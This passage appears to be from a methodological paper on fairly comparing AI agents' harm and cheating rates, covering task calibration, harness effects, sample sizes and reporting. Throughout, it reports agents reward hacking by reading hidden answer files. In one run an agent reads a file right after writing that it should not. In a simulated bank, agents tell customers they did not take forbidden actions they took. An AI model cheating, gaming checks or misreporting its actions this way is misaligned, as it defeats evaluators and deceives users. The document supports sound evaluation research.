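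Harm per discovered exploit can also be misleading. An agent that searches for a leaked answer only when it intends to cheat will use every one it finds, so its rate of harm per discovered exploit is 100 percent even if it cheats in only 1 percent of runs. Evaluators should record whether the agent came across the exploit during ordinary work or went looking for it.

They can also try to make the exploit equally easy for every model to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested how much this matters by hiding a file containing the answer to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions told the agent where the file was. At the next, the file was in the agent's home folder among decoys, so listing the folder was enough to find it. The later levels put it deeper among more decoys, and the hardest level also encrypted it and stored the key elsewhere. Each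 of the five models ran 30 times at each level.

For three models, the hack rate fell steadily as the file became harder to find. The other two, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every run at the easiest level and in none of the 150 runs at the five harder levels. The game was the same at every level, so each model's p should have been the same too. An evaluator would have called these two models completely dishonest or completely honest depending on where the file was.

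The rates don't show why this happened. The two models may never have listed the folder, or they may have taken the instructions at the easiest level as permission to use the file. Telling every agent about an exploit removes differences in which agents find it, but it can also make the exploit look allowed. It is better to put the clue in material the agent has to read to do the task honestly.

The comparison also depends on the type of exploit. On the benchmark's games with a hidden solution file, GPT-5.4 mini never hacked, while Grok 4.1 Fast hacked in 56 percent of its three-game series. On games with a planted bug, GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 40 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast's was 32 percent. A weak model can also trigger a bug by accident, for example by putting a large disk on a small one in the Tower of Hanoi, so some of its recorded hacks may be mistakes.

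Stronger models may be more likely to suspect that they are being tested, but it is hard to tell how this affects their behavior. In *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 74.6 percent of episodes in which they voiced such a suspicion and 62.3 percent of the others. These suspicions include suspecting that a shortcut is bait, which usually requires finding the shortcut, so agents probably had a chance to cheat in a larger share of the episodes in which they voiced a suspicion.

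### Runs in which the agent does little work

An agent can also have a low harm rate because it barely attempts the task. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut in the data. Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 20.8 percent of runs. But it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and in the other 79 its rate was 46.8 percent, close to GPT-5.4's 50 percent.

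A harness can have the same effect. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), moving GPT-5.3 Codex to a different harness cut the rate of successful attacks on it from 23.1 to 3.8 percent. But in the new harness, the agent also rarely made the harmless changes that users asked for.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by pairing every risky coding task with a harmless twin that needs the same workflow. It scores an agent's safety only on tasks whose twin the agent completed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92 percent of the twins and caused harm on 20.9 percent of the corresponding risky tasks. The harms include leaking data and running untrusted code, which a less able agent might not get far enough into the work to do. Low ability can therefore make a model look safer on these harms, which is the reverse of the problem with cheating.

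This method scores each model only on the tasks it can do, so it doesn't match difficulty across models. A stronger model is scored on harder tasks than a model that completes only 60 percent of the twins. Comparing two models only on tasks whose twins they both completed would at least keep the tasks the same.

### Longer tasks for stronger models

Calibration can give the strong model a longer task, as with the extra disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose the weak model in the classifier example took 12,000 steps over its 600 runs and the strong one took 21,600, counting steps in each run only up to the first harmful action. The weak model then has 5.0 first harmful actions per 1,000 steps and the strong model has 4.2, so the strong model misbehaves slightly less often per step even though it misbehaves more often per run.

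The rate per step is the better comparison if every step is a new chance to misbehave. If agents decide at the start whether to cheat, dividing by steps makes long tasks look safer than they are. An evaluator can check this by plotting, for each model, the share of runs with a harmful action by step 5, step 10 and so on. If the two curves overlap until the weak model's runs end, the stronger model's extra harm probably comes from its longer task.

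There is evidence that agents often cheat only after working for a while. In *BenchShield* (2026), agents did legitimate work before exploiting the environment. In one *CheatBench* run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected before it looked for a colleague's file. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, then read it in the next command. If the run had stopped after six rejections, the evaluator would have recorded it as honest.

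Counting only the first harmful action in each run also prevents a few runs from getting a lot of weight, since agents that have hacked once tend to do it again. *BenchShield* found 419 separate exploits in 314 runs, and 80 of those runs had more than one.

Time limits should match too, or the evaluator should report the difference. On *CheatBench*'s jigsaw puzzles, Claude Fable 5.1 had 60 minutes, GPT-6 Astra had 30 or 60, and the other agents had 30. Fable and Astra cheated on every puzzle, but the extra time may not have mattered, because four of the agents with 30 minutes also cheated on every puzzle.

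### The harness

*CheatBench* ran six models both in their developers' harnesses and in Terminus-2, a general-purpose harness. The table shows their average cheating rates across nine task categories.

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 41.6% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.7% | 49.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.8% | 91.6% |
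| Grok 4.6 | 86.4% | 86.9% |

Muse Spark, made by Meta, went from the lowest rate of the six to the highest. On the writing task, its rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. Honest work could not pass the checker in either harness, so a change in p can't explain that rise. Meta's harness may give the model different instructions or tools, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Most other studies find smaller effects. Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a shared harness and found no significant change in either. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that the scaffold, another word for the software around the model, explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results on four safety benchmarks. But large effects in opposite directions cancelled out in this average. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, one scaffold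 lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in a simulated bank. One model ranked first at following the bank's rules when the harness included a reviewer, but last when it had to search for the rules. Even with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness, the evidence that harnesses affect models differently was only suggestive.

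Harnesses also change p. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the five harnesses had average success rates within about two points of each other, but GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7 percent of attempts in one and 53.2 percent in another. *ClawsBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's success rate was 29 points higher in OpenAI's harness than in a shared one, and its rate of unsafe actions was 10 points higher. Evaluators should therefore measure p and harm in the same harness, preferably the one people will use.

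### How many runs to make

With the same 80 percent chance of detection, the earlier formula gives about 700 runs per model to distinguish harm rates of 10 and 15 percent, and about 200 to distinguish 10 and 20 percent. Low rates take more runs, with about 2,300 per model needed to distinguish 1 from 2 percent.

Many published comparisons are smaller. Prasad and colleagues ran each agent about 180 times, so most of their rates are accurate to within 6 or 7 percentage points. This is enough to separate Claude Opus 4.6 (76.1 percent) from GPT-5.4 (50 percent), but not Claude Sonnet 4.6 (69.4 percent) from Gemini 3 Flash (65.3 percent). *CheatBench*'s protein task has 20 targets, so Muse Spark's 10 percent and Claude Opus 5.5's 20 percent differ by two runs.

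The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same task tend to end alike. If an evaluator runs each task m times and the correlation between two runs of a task is ρ, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of about:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.1 and 20 runs per task, the required number of runs rises from 700 to about 2,000. With five runs per task, it rises only to about 1,000, so adding tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones.

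Testing both conditions on the same cases can reduce the number of runs needed. In Huyut's study, adding a reviewer cut the violation rate from 9.6 to 6.4 percent. Detecting a change of that size with separate cases would take about 1,100 episodes per condition. Huyut had 624 per condition, using the same cases in both. In 24 pairs the violation occurred only without the reviewer, and in four it occurred only with the reviewer, which is strong evidence of a real effect. Pairing helps less after calibration, because the two models get different versions of each task.

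### Carrying the uncertainty in p into the result

The final interval should include the sampling error in p as well as in the harm rates. One way to do this is the bootstrap, which resamples the data. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and redraws each task's clean runs and harm runs in the same way. The evaluator then recalculates p, the matched harm rates and the gap between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the gaps gives the interval.

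The classifier example has only one task, so the evaluator resamples only the runs. The weak model succeeded in 18 of 40 clean runs and the strong model in 22 of 40, so neither is exactly at p = 0.5. If harm falls in a straight line to zero at p = 1, the evaluator can adjust each rate:

estimated h(0.5) = observed harm rate × 0.5 / (1 − p)

This gives 9.1 percent for the weak model and 16.7 percent for the strong one, a gap of 7.6 points. If the evaluator treats the two values of p as exact, the 95 percent interval for the gap is about 4 to 11 points. Resampling the clean runs as well widens the interval to about 1 to 17 points. With 200 clean runs per model and the same success rates, this wider interval would shrink to about 3 to 13 points.

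Resampling fails when a model succeeds in all of its clean runs or none of them, because every new draw gives the same result and p appears to have no uncertainty. The evaluator can instead draw p from a beta distribution after adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. More clean runs are particularly useful when success is rare. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), differences between repeated runs made up 18 percent of the variation in results overall, but 40 percent on a set of tasks that agents rarely completed.

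Resampling doesn't remove bias. If errors in p have put tasks in the wrong bands, the interval will be centered on the wrong value.

### Repeating the comparison under other conditions

Since harm curves can cross, the evaluator should repeat the comparison at two or three target success rates, such as 20, 50 and 80 percent, and choose the main target before measuring harm. Testing two identical models at three targets gives up to a 14 percent chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5 percent level. The Holm correction, which Huyut uses, keeps that chance at 5 percent by setting a stricter threshold for the smallest of the three significance values.

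Varying the instructions is also worthwhile, because models that score about the same under one set can score very differently under another. With its standard prompts, *CheatBench* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 47.4 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 46 percent. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents to do their own work, Astra's score fell to 4.2 percent and Fable's to 16.3 percent.

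Gringras registered the study's main plan in advance, then checked how much such choices matter by repeating the analysis for 18 combinations of three choices, such as which benchmarks to include, and for 384 combinations of nine. Changing the scoring method to detect refusals by keyword instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

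An evaluator comparing harm rates could repeat the comparison for every combination of three targets, two definitions of harm, two harnesses and two ways of handling unclear runs, which makes 24 combinations. The useful result is how many of them rank the same model as worse, and which choices reverse the ranking. Even if all 24 agreed, they would not be 24 separate confirmations, because many of them use the same runs.

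### What to report

The table shows how an evaluator might report the classifier comparison. All the numbers are invented, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Item | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, for clean and harm runs | Harness X, version 1.4 | Harness X, version 1.4 |
| Raw harm rate, both models at 88% required accuracy | 54 of 300, 18% (14–23%) | 18 of 300, 6% (4–9%) |
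| Adjusted feature: required accuracy | 84% | 92% |
| p, from new clean runs | 18 of 40, 45% (31–60%) | 22 of 40, 55% (40–69%) |
| Matched harm rate, all runs | 60 of 600, 10% (8–13%) | 90 of 600, 15% (12–18%) |
| Estimated harm rate at exactly p = 0.5 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Matched harm rate near p = 0.2, all runs | 48 of 300, 16% (12–21%) | 72 of 300, 24% (20–29%) |
| Runs that found the leaked labels | 150 of 600, 25% | 360 of 600, 60% |
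| Harm among runs that found them | 60 of 150, 40% | 90 of 360, 25% |
| First harmful actions per 1,000 steps | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Tasks dropped | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3, both still too easy at the hardest setting |

A report should give the denominator for each rate. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a cybersecurity task using an answer from the internet, and one in which o3 did. The number of attempts per task varied between models, so these counts alone don't show which model did this at a higher rate.

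The harness needs its own row because a score without it leaves out part of the experiment, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues. The report should also explain how the evaluator detected harm. In 26 percent of the violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have missed those violations.

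Dropped tasks matter because the models may differ most on them. *HarnessSafe* (2026) leaves out cases that a harness can't run rather than counting them as safe. In the invented example, the evaluator dropped two tasks because they were too easy for the strong model, so the comparison covers only one kind of work.

The weak model has the higher raw harm rate in the table, but the strong model has the higher matched rate at both targets. The discovery rates suggest that this is because the strong model finds the leaked labels more often. To test this, the evaluator could mention the label file in a log that both models must read, then measure harm again. If the weak model's harm rate then rises above the strong model's, the matched gap came from discovery. If the strong model's rate is still higher, it is probably more willing to use the file.
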